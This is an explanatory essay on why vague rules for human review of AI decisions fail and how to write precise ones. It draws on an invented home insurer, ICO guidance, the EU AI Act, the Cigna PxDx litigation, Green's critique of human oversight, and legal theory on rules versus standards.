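# Why vague human review rules for AI decisions fail, and how to write precise ones

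## What a human review rule has to settle

A human review rule is a written rule that states which of an AI system's decisions a person must examine, who examines them, and what power that person has. Insurers, banks, employers and public bodies need such rules once they let software make decisions that their staff used to make. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires organisations to let people obtain human intervention when a significant decision about them had no meaningful human involvement.

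Researchers do not agree on what "human oversight" means. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a broad definition, in which at least one person supervises an AI system and typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. A manager with a stop button that nobody ever presses would meet this definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This definition is more useful for anyone writing a rule, because it makes the test the reduction in harm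 rather than the presence of a person.

Two people could follow a rule such as "a human reviews only important cases" exactly and still review entirely different cases, because the rule doesn't define "important".

Suppose a home insurer's whole rule is that sentence. The insurer and its figures are invented. Its AI system decides 10,000 claims a month, spread over 20 working days. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, then pays or refuses the claim. Unless the claim goes to a person first, no one at the company looks at it before the money or the refusal letter goes out. The company has three reviewers for such claims, each with 360 minutes of review time a day, and a careful review takes 12 minutes.

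### Deciding, recommending and acting

An AI system recommends when a person weighs its output and makes the decision. It decides when its output becomes the organisation's answer unless somebody steps in. It acts when it also carries out that answer, by moving money, sending a letter or changing a record. The insurer's system could show the same "refuse" output to a claims handler, enter it as the company's answer, or enter it and then email the customer and close the file.

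An organisation's name for its system does not determine whether the system makes decisions. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A program that rejects payment cards the business chose in advance not to accept makes no decision of its own, because a human already made it. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the decision is the manager's. But an algorithm that predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift is making a decision itself.

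It can be hard to tell whether a score counts as a decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a car insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts to produce a risk score and bases the premium on it. If no person is meaningfully involved, setting the premium this way is an automated decision, even though the score itself may look like mere information. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

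Baum and Laux's account of human involvement provides a practical test, which is whether the process still produces an answer without the person. If claims would still be paid and refused, the system is making the decisions, whatever the organisation's documents call it. Baum and Laux use "decision" for any output of the process, including one that triggers an action. This broad definition suits a review rule because a payment can need review as much as a verdict does.

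AI agents are systems that complete tasks and use tools, often with little supervision. One agent may take many steps on a single claim, so the rule also has to specify which steps must wait for a person's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible by construction for an agent that works through a long task. A rule can still require approval for a few steps, but they need to be chosen with care. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, and cites human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice.

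### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that give the human different roles. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help train the model. "Human on the loop" is also used inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves it for the supervision of low-risk systems, while Baum and Laux argue that the oversight the AI Act requires for high-risk systems is on-the-loop. A review rule is clearer if it avoids both phrases and states whether the person or the AI acts first and how many cases the person sees.

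| Arrangement | Who acts first | Share of cases a person sees | Can the person stop a decision before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | The AI system proposes, and nothing happens until a person approves | All | Yes |
| Review of escalated cases | The AI system settles most cases alone and passes some to a person | Whatever share the rule picks out | Yes, if the escalated case waits |
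| Checks on a sample | The AI system decides every case, and a person examines some of them | Whatever share the organisation chooses | Only if the whole batch waits for the check |
| Review after the fact | The AI system decides every case, and each decision takes effect | Those that a complaint, a loss or an audit brings up | No, though the person may be able to reverse it |

Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve every case. The person is a "gate", and the process produces no decision without their contribution. At the insurer, all 10,000 claims would wait for a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Baum and Laux add that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight.

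*Escalation* means sending a case from the AI system to a person. A rule built on it mixes two roles, which is one reason people describe escalation so loosely. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route. The driver is a gate for lane changes because the car can't make them without confirmation. For the route, the driver is what Baum and Laux call a "switch", someone who can redirect a process that runs without them. An insurer could likewise require a signature for large claims and let small ones through without one.

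However, an escalated claim does not necessarily wait for a reviewer's decision. Baum and Laux discuss an older scale of automation with a level at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next level up, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. If the reviewer is off sick, the customer's claim waits at the first level, but at the second the computer carries out its suggestion when the time runs out.

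Checking a sample mostly informs the organisation about the system, and only a few customers' claims get a second look. If the check happens after the letters have gone out, the findings can change future decisions, for instance by prompting new settings or retraining. If the insurer holds a day's decisions until the check is over, the reviewer can still correct the claims in the sample. Baum and Laux distinguish the two cases by whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, not by how many hours have passed. Unlike the other partial arrangements, a random sample reaches ordinary claims that no criterion picks out and no customer complains about.

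The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful human involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked. This does not make sampling unlawful, but the unchecked decisions count as solely automated, and where their effects are significant, the organisation owes the people concerned the legal safeguards. The guidance is still a draft, which the ICO put out for consultation on 31 March 2026 as groundwork for a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the office's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

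The law also provides for review after a decision has been made. The safeguards in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* include the means to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. But the ICO's examples of processes without meaningful human involvement include a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm and has a person look only if the customer challenges the result. At the insurer, a customer who assumes a wrong refusal is final will not complain, so no reviewer will see the file.

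An organisation can combine several of these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching them to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and looser supervision for the rest. The rule "A human reviews only important cases" most naturally describes escalation, but a company that reviews important cases only after customers complain could use the same words.

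### What the sentence leaves open

Researchers are almost as vague about human review as companies are. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. The review did not cover company policies, but the insurer's sentence has the same gaps and several others.

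1. Which cases are important? Perhaps the large claims, or every refusal, or a claim from a family that cannot live in its house, or one on which the system's own estimate is shaky. To sort claims the insurer needs an *escalation criterion*, an observable feature of a case that causes escalation, such as an amount, a type of action or an estimated chance of error. It also needs a *threshold*, the value of the criterion at which escalation begins. The ICO, which names the denial of insurance among the effects to consider, proposes a cautious default for the legal safeguards: an organisation that cannot confidently separate the people whom its decisions affect significantly from everyone else should apply the safeguards to all.

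2. Who judges that a case is important? It could be the AI system, a fixed test that the insurer wrote beforehand, an employee who skims the incoming claims, or the customer. If it is the AI system, one misreading can do double damage. A system that mistakes serious water damage for a dripping tap may refuse the claim and also rate it as trivial.

3. At what moment does the review happen? For the ICO, involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to a person, while the reviewer can still change it. The insurer's sentence would be just as true of a review in the following month.

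4. Who reviews? Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ask whether the human should understand the business process or the AI tool and the places where it might fail. An experienced claims handler and a data scientist would find different errors. Naming two people is no cure by itself. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would fall between its two designated overseers.

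5. With what information? A reviewer who sees only "refuse, high confidence" can do little except agree. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, and it fails when the cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. For a refused claim the cues would include the photographs, the policy wording and the reason for the refusal.

6. With what power? Dinstein and Kim distinguish a person who can override the tool from one who can merely observe and report. The ICO asks for discretion and authority to alter the decision, and for training in the system's logic and limits. The insurer also has to say how far the power reaches: to this one claim, or to stopping the system when the same mistake keeps turning up.

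7. By when? A customer with a burst pipe cannot wait as long as one with a stolen bicycle, and the sentence sets no deadline for either.

8. What happens if nobody answers? With a gate, the claim sits in the queue. With a switch, the AI system's decision stands. Somebody will have built one or the other into the software, possibly without noticing that it was a choice.

The answers depend on one another. A short deadline helps the customer if missing it sends the case to a second reviewer, but hurts the customer if the system's refusal then takes effect. All of the answers also depend on how many reviews three people can do well.

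### Terms for the work and its results

*Review load* is the number of reviews a rule produces in a period, multiplied by the time each takes. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of reviews the available people can do carefully in that period. The insurer sets its review load through the rule it writes. The insurer's reviewer capacity depends on the three reviewers, the minutes they have each day and the time a careful review takes, so rewording the rule does not increase it.

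*Nominal oversight* is human review that exists in a policy or on a screen, whether or not it can change decisions. *Operational oversight* is human review that finds and changes wrong decisions before they do harm. The two can look identical from outside, with the same staff and buttons. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of human control.

Telling them apart requires measurement. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed AI decisions that reviewers change, whether rightly or wrongly. Override rates are easy to collect, but a high one doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. A reviewer who tossed a coin to decide whether to reverse each decision would have an override rate of about 50%. A very low rate could mean that the AI system is nearly always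 right, or that the reviewers suffer from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The catch rate would answer the question, but to calculate it the insurer must know which decisions were wrong, and if it generally knew that, it would not need reviewers. One way to address this problem is to use a *planted error*, a known wrong decision that someone puts into the review queue to see whether the reviewer corrects it.

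## Oversight on paper and oversight in practice

The invented insurer could settle several of these questions in writing and still have no working review. Suppose it requires one of its three reviewers to confirm every refusal before the letter goes out. The reviewer has handled claims for fifteen years and has full authority to overturn the AI system. Her screen lists claim numbers, which link to the files, with the word "refuse" beside each and a button below that confirms the whole list. The insurer can truthfully tell its customers that an experienced person confirms every refusal, even though she never opens a file.

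Her review is nominal oversight. Operational oversight depends on four conditions:

1. The reviewer sees the case before the decision takes effect. For a refused claim, the case is the photographs, the customer's account and the policy wording. A claim number is no substitute.
2. The reviewer has the information, time and competence to judge the case. If the insurer sent all 500 of a day's claims to its three reviewers, each claim would get a little over two minutes, and a careful review takes 12.
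3. The reviewer may change the result. If confirming takes one click but overturning takes a form and a manager's signature, the reviewer has less power than the policy suggests.
4. The reviewer sometimes does change the result.

The reviewer who never opens the file has the competence and the authority, but she doesn't have the information when she confirms the list, even though it is one click away. She sees only the AI system's answer, so she has no reason to change anything. An insurer can grant authority with one sentence in a job description, but whether she has the information and a reason to change an answer depends on what she does every day.

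The fourth condition does not set a minimum number of reversals. A month without any is as ambiguous as any other low override rate, and reviewers could meet a minimum by reversing correct decisions.

All four conditions apply to each case separately, so a reviewer using the same screen can provide operational oversight of some decisions and nominal oversight of others in a single afternoon.

### The manager who glanced at the "red" candidates

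The ICO found this pattern when it looked at recruitment. Many employers use tools that score applicants on their written answers and skills tests, with weights that recruiters set for traits such as adaptability. According to Chambers, a legal directory, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, though the law firm A&O Shearman puts the number at over 30. The employers described their hiring process, and the ICO looked at evidence of what their managers did with the scores. It also held a roundtable with stakeholders and drew on research into public attitudes.

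Most of the employers believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), a chapter of the resulting report. The employers generally required managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates for the next stage by hand. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. When there were many applications, employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores.

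One case study describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

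The ICO's evidence is more useful for understanding how review fails than for estimating how often it fails across the economy. The ICO's conversations covered about 30 employers, and the chapter reports its findings as "most" and "frequently" rather than as counts. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

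Even a diligent manager in the case study could skip the red candidates' answers, because the job is to fill a post. Reading the green candidates' answers helps with that, while reading the red ones mostly confirms rejections. The score therefore both recommends whom to reject and determines whose answers the manager reads. If the tool wrongly rates a strong candidate red, the manager is unlikely to notice, because the rating leads the manager to skip the answers that would reveal the mistake.

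Employers also get little feedback about such mistakes. A weak candidate with a green score will probably disappoint someone at the interview or on the job, but a strong candidate with a red score goes to work somewhere else, and the employer never learns of the error.

The same could happen at the insurer. Reviewers might read the claims that the AI system proposed to pay, because a wrong payment costs the company money, but confirm the refusals in bulk. The average review time might still look respectable even if they spent only seconds on each refusal, because the minutes spent on payments would raise the average.

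The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they make automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards. Designing the scoring model doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because that work happened long before anyone applied and could not change the outcome for a particular person. The ICO does accept a process in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides.

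### Signatures without reading

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna allegedly rejected claims without looking at them. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim included a test or procedure that was not on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require such a review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

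Former employees told the reporters that the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average. At the same speed, a single reviewer at the invented home insurer could clear the month's 10,000 claims in 200 minutes.

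Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little for oversight, because either way software picked out the claim and a person signed the refusal.

Cigna gives a fuller defence in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the refusal if they agreed that the service was medically unnecessary. Its account doesn't mention patients' medical records. The codes may be enough to show that a claim breaks a coverage rule, but they are unlikely to show why a particular patient needed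 an unusual test.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to the patients, their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors were the ones using the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

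The judge did not decide how Cigna's doctors worked, because a court at that stage generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six named patients, so those three could not sue over it.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named patients remained in the case by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable the two sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. A similar class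 action is under way in Connecticut.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The California court was interpreting an insurance plan. In Europe, data protection law applies a related test to any organisation that makes significant automated decisions about people.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" creates a loophole. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that, by the letter of such laws, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid them. This gives organisations a reason to add a person who does nothing. European regulators tried to close the loophole with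 guidance that the oversight must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture".

The *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21) narrowed the gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On this reasoning, article 22 still covers the score when a bank employee signs the refusal, if the bank relies heavily on the score. The Court set no figure for how heavy the reliance must be.

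Under UK statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (UK GDPR, article 22A). Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes the fit scores that employers use. The ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before the organisation applies it, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or simply applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate.

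The reviewer who never opens the file shows why the question needs both halves. She has the authority, discretion and competence described in the first half, but her daily work matches the second. An insurer that checked only her job description would misclassify her.

The ICO's guidance on the test is still a draft, and consultation on it closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Regulations that took effect on 12 May require the ICO to prepare the statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year. The details may change, but the basic position probably won't, because the ICO's earlier guidance also ruled out rubber-stamping.

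Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so a provider could meet every design requirement and a customer's staff could still confirm lists without reading them.

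Article 14(5) is far more exact. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

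The paragraph specifies which outputs need review, how many people must review them, what those people must do and what happens if they don't. The rule "a human reviews only important cases" leaves all of this open. The paragraph does not guarantee a careful check, because both reviewers could still just glance at the match.

None of these duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Annex III uses include recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. In insurance, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so Article 14 would probably never bind the invented home insurer. The insurer could still copy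 the form of 14(5) for its own rule.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green thinks that requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. He collected 41 policy documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight, though none of the seven defines the word precisely. His argument runs as follows:

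1. Policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Lawmakers assume that this person will catch errors and bias and will take individual circumstances into account.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore fails to remove the dangers that led lawmakers to impose it.
4. Officials and the public believe that it does remove them. They accept algorithms that they would otherwise reject, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the screen.
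5. Policymakers should therefore stop relying on human oversight as the main protection.

Green's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Green supports with experiments on how people use automated advice and cases from policing and the courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk assessment tools, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Green's view, human oversight protected no one in either case.

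He also explains why the task is so hard. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

For the fourth premise, Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who used the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

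Green also cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score isn't allowed to change the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve concerns about its quality.

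### Reviewers who did correct errors

The best evidence against Green's second premise comes from a study he cites. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them. Green accepts that staff overrode many errors but cites a larger body of evidence that points the other way.

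In another example from the Cigna reporting, the company refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on his first appeal. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record, noted that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and found the test justified. Cigna paid, but that decision came seven months after the test, and only because van Terheyden, a physician himself, kept appealing. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica.

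One case proves little about reviewers in general, but the outside doctor and the hotline staff both had evidence that did not come from the software. Much of Green's material concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. An insurance reviewer can often compare the AI system's answer with a photograph or a clause in the policy. Green's pessimism may therefore apply less to insurance claims than to bail hearings, provided that the reviewer opens the file.

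His reading of the judges is also open to dispute. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may be weighing things the tool ignores, so a departure from the score isn't automatically a mistake. But this objection doesn't explain why Black defendants fare worse than white defendants with the same score.

Green says that how much human oversight could improve is an open empirical question. He mentions promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem.

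He argues that even reliable reviewers would make it easier for the people who chose and configured the system to escape responsibility. He also objects to treating frequent overrides as a good sign, because an algorithm that needs constant correction should be improved or withdrawn. At the insurer, a reviewer who keeps reversing the same kind of refusal needs a way to get the system changed, and a named manager has to be accountable if nothing happens.

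Green still wants humans to oversee government algorithms. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. A private insurer has no such public process, but it can meet the demand for evidence. Before it tells customers that a person checks refusals, it can test whether its three reviewers catch the wrong ones.

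## Why "important" cannot be applied as written

A test of the insurer's reviewers covers only the claims that reach them. Under the rule, those are the "important" claims, but "important" has several meanings, each with unclear boundaries.

Philosophers distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, which means having several meanings. The entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and adds that most words are both vague and ambiguous. "Child", for example, can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. The second meaning is vague because nothing in the word fixes the day on which someone stops being a child.

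Ambiguity is easier to remove than vagueness, because the writer only has to state which meaning they intended. Stating it doesn't settle borderline cases, though. Someone who defines "child" as anyone under eighteen is giving the word a sharper meaning than it has in ordinary English, for their own purposes, and they have to choose the cutoff.

More information doesn't always help a reviewer decide whether a claim is important. If she can't tell whether a £900 claim is important because she hasn't looked at the damage, she can open the file. But if she has read the whole file and still can't tell, another document won't help.

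The usual illustration is the sorites paradox. A £9,000 claim is large, and taking one pound off a large claim seems to leave a large claim. But anyone who accepts this step 8,990 times has to call a £10 claim large. The insurer must therefore draw a line, which will look arbitrary to a customer who is one pound on the wrong side of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people judge such sharpened meanings by how simple and fruitful they are and how much ordinary usage they preserve, since nobody can establish that one of them is true. The insurer can therefore choose the line that prevents the most harm for the same review time.

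Adding "if in doubt, review it" doesn't remove the problem, because "doubtful" is as vague as "important", and a confident employee will have fewer doubts than a nervous one.

### Five claims on which the meanings disagree

At the insurer, "important" could mean that the claim involves a large loss, the AI system has probably made an error, the result is irreversible, the decision has a legal effect on a person, or the system has rarely processed this kind of claim. The insurer and the example claims below are invented.

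| Claim and the AI system's decision | Large loss to the insurer? | Likely error? | Irreversible? | Legal effect on the customer? | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses £150 for a broken front-door lock to a customer with no savings | No | No | Partly | Yes, it denies a claim under the policy | No |
| Pays £9,000 for a routine kitchen fire to a builder the insurer uses every week | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the customer's favour | No |
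| Refuses £700 for a storm-damaged fence on the basis of blurred photographs | No | Yes | No | Yes, it denies a claim under the policy | No |
| Pays £300 for a water-damaged piano and orders a contractor to scrap it | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the customer's favour | No |
| Pays £600 for scorch marks behind a home battery, the first such claim | No | Hard to tell | No | Yes, in the customer's favour | Yes |

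Two reasonable readers could disagree about whether the lock claim or the kitchen fire is important. If the system overpaid the builder by 5%, the insurer would lose £450, three times the value of the whole lock claim. Someone who looks after the company's money would therefore review the fire and ignore the lock. Someone concerned about the customer would review the lock, because the customer has no savings to replace it and sleeps in a house with a front door that doesn't close properly. Even if the insurer reversed the refusal a month later and paid the £150, the customer would already have lived that way for a month. Even "a large loss" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose loss counts.

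The system may report high confidence on the battery claim, but it has never had a similar claim to learn from, so that confidence means little. A reader who takes "important" to mean "probably wrong" and trusts the system's confidence would skip the claim, while one who takes it to mean "new" would want to see it regardless.

A finance director, a data scientist and a lawyer could all approve the insurer's sentence, each assuming that it covers the claims they worry about. Such sentences may get into policies easily partly because the people approving them don't have to agree on which claims are important. Each employee who applies the rule then has to decide that separately.

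Adding a number to the rule does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose the insurer decides that a claim is important if it is "over £5,000". A customer claims £9,000 and the AI system pays £1,500. The amount claimed and the £7,500 shortfall are both over £5,000, but the payment is not, so two readers could disagree about whether this claim needs a review.

The insurer can write a separate criterion for each meaning of "important" it cares about, but this will require more reviews.

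### Judging importance before anyone has reviewed the case

The rule would still be defective if everybody agreed on what "important" meant, because it requires somebody to know already which claims are important when the review begins. To know that, somebody or something must first have looked at each claim.

If a person decides whether each claim is important, that person has to look at every claim, which the rule was supposed to avoid. A quick look takes less time than a review, but at one minute each, 10,000 claims would take nearly half of the 21,600 minutes that the three reviewers have in a month. For some meanings of "important", a quick look wouldn't be enough. To find out whether the system has misread a photograph, the reviewer has to study it and compare it with the system's answer, which is most of the review.

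If the AI system judges which claims are important, it controls when humans review its work. A misreading that makes its decision wrong will tend to make its judgment of importance wrong too. Reviewers would mainly see claims the system had flagged as difficult, and a claim it had misread without detecting the error would go through unreviewed.

A second AI system could do the sorting. This helps if the two systems make different mistakes, but the sorter also needs checking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such a sorter. A language model read descriptions of software tools that AI agents use and labelled each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one type of action. The sorter's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rules should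 have stopped. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted from 4% to 7%. The model was confident in most of the labels that were dangerously wrong. The test set contained many deliberately difficult tools, so the percentages would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

Hospitals avoid this circularity when deciding which patients a doctor should see first, but they pay a triage nurse to see every patient. Triage is also fast because the nurse measures things like pulse and temperature, which indicate danger without a diagnosis.

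The insurer can get out of the circle in a similar way, by deciding beforehand which observable facts will send a claim to a person. One such fact is the amount the customer typed into the claim form, which ordinary software can compare with a threshold without judging the claim. If the amount came from the AI system's own reading of a builder's estimate, however, the circle would be back, since a misread estimate could keep the claim below the threshold. Another observable fact is whether the outcome is a refusal. The AI system might be badly wrong to refuse, but the refusal is easy to detect because the company can't send a refusal letter without recording the refusal.

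### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or other official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. By this definition the insurer's "review rule" is a standard, because "important" has no definite content until somebody applies it to a claim.

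Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by cost. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, both for people who want to know what to do and for the official who judges them later. The insurer would write its rule once and apply it 10,000 times a month, so even a small saving on each claim would soon outweigh the cost of several days of careful drafting. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires, and the same is presumably true of claims staff.

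A standard such as reasonable care works because a court can apply it after an accident, and other drivers learn from its judgments what to expect. But if an insurer's system doesn't send a claim to human review, nobody considers whether the claim was important unless the customer complains or an auditor happens to choose that file. "Important" therefore stays undefined for the claims where a definition matters most.

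There is still a serious case for standards, and its classic statement is *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. He calls this open texture, and he doesn't think better drafting could remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't fully decided what they want. Until someone turns up with a toy car, they have never had to weigh the peace of the park against the pleasure of children.

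Hart warns that fixing a definition in advance settles future questions "in the dark". The insurer could define an important claim today as one for fire, flood or theft above a certain amount. It would then have decided that nobody needs to review a claim for a damaged home battery, before anyone had thought about batteries.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further with a counterexample retold in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). A group of patriots wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that one can't tell whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is for. At the insurer, an engineer might file a made-up £9,000 claim to test a software update. The claim would meet any criterion based on the amount, but reviewing it would take 12 minutes and protect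 nobody. Such cases are a good reason to write a criterion's purpose next to it, so that people can recognise when following it makes no sense.

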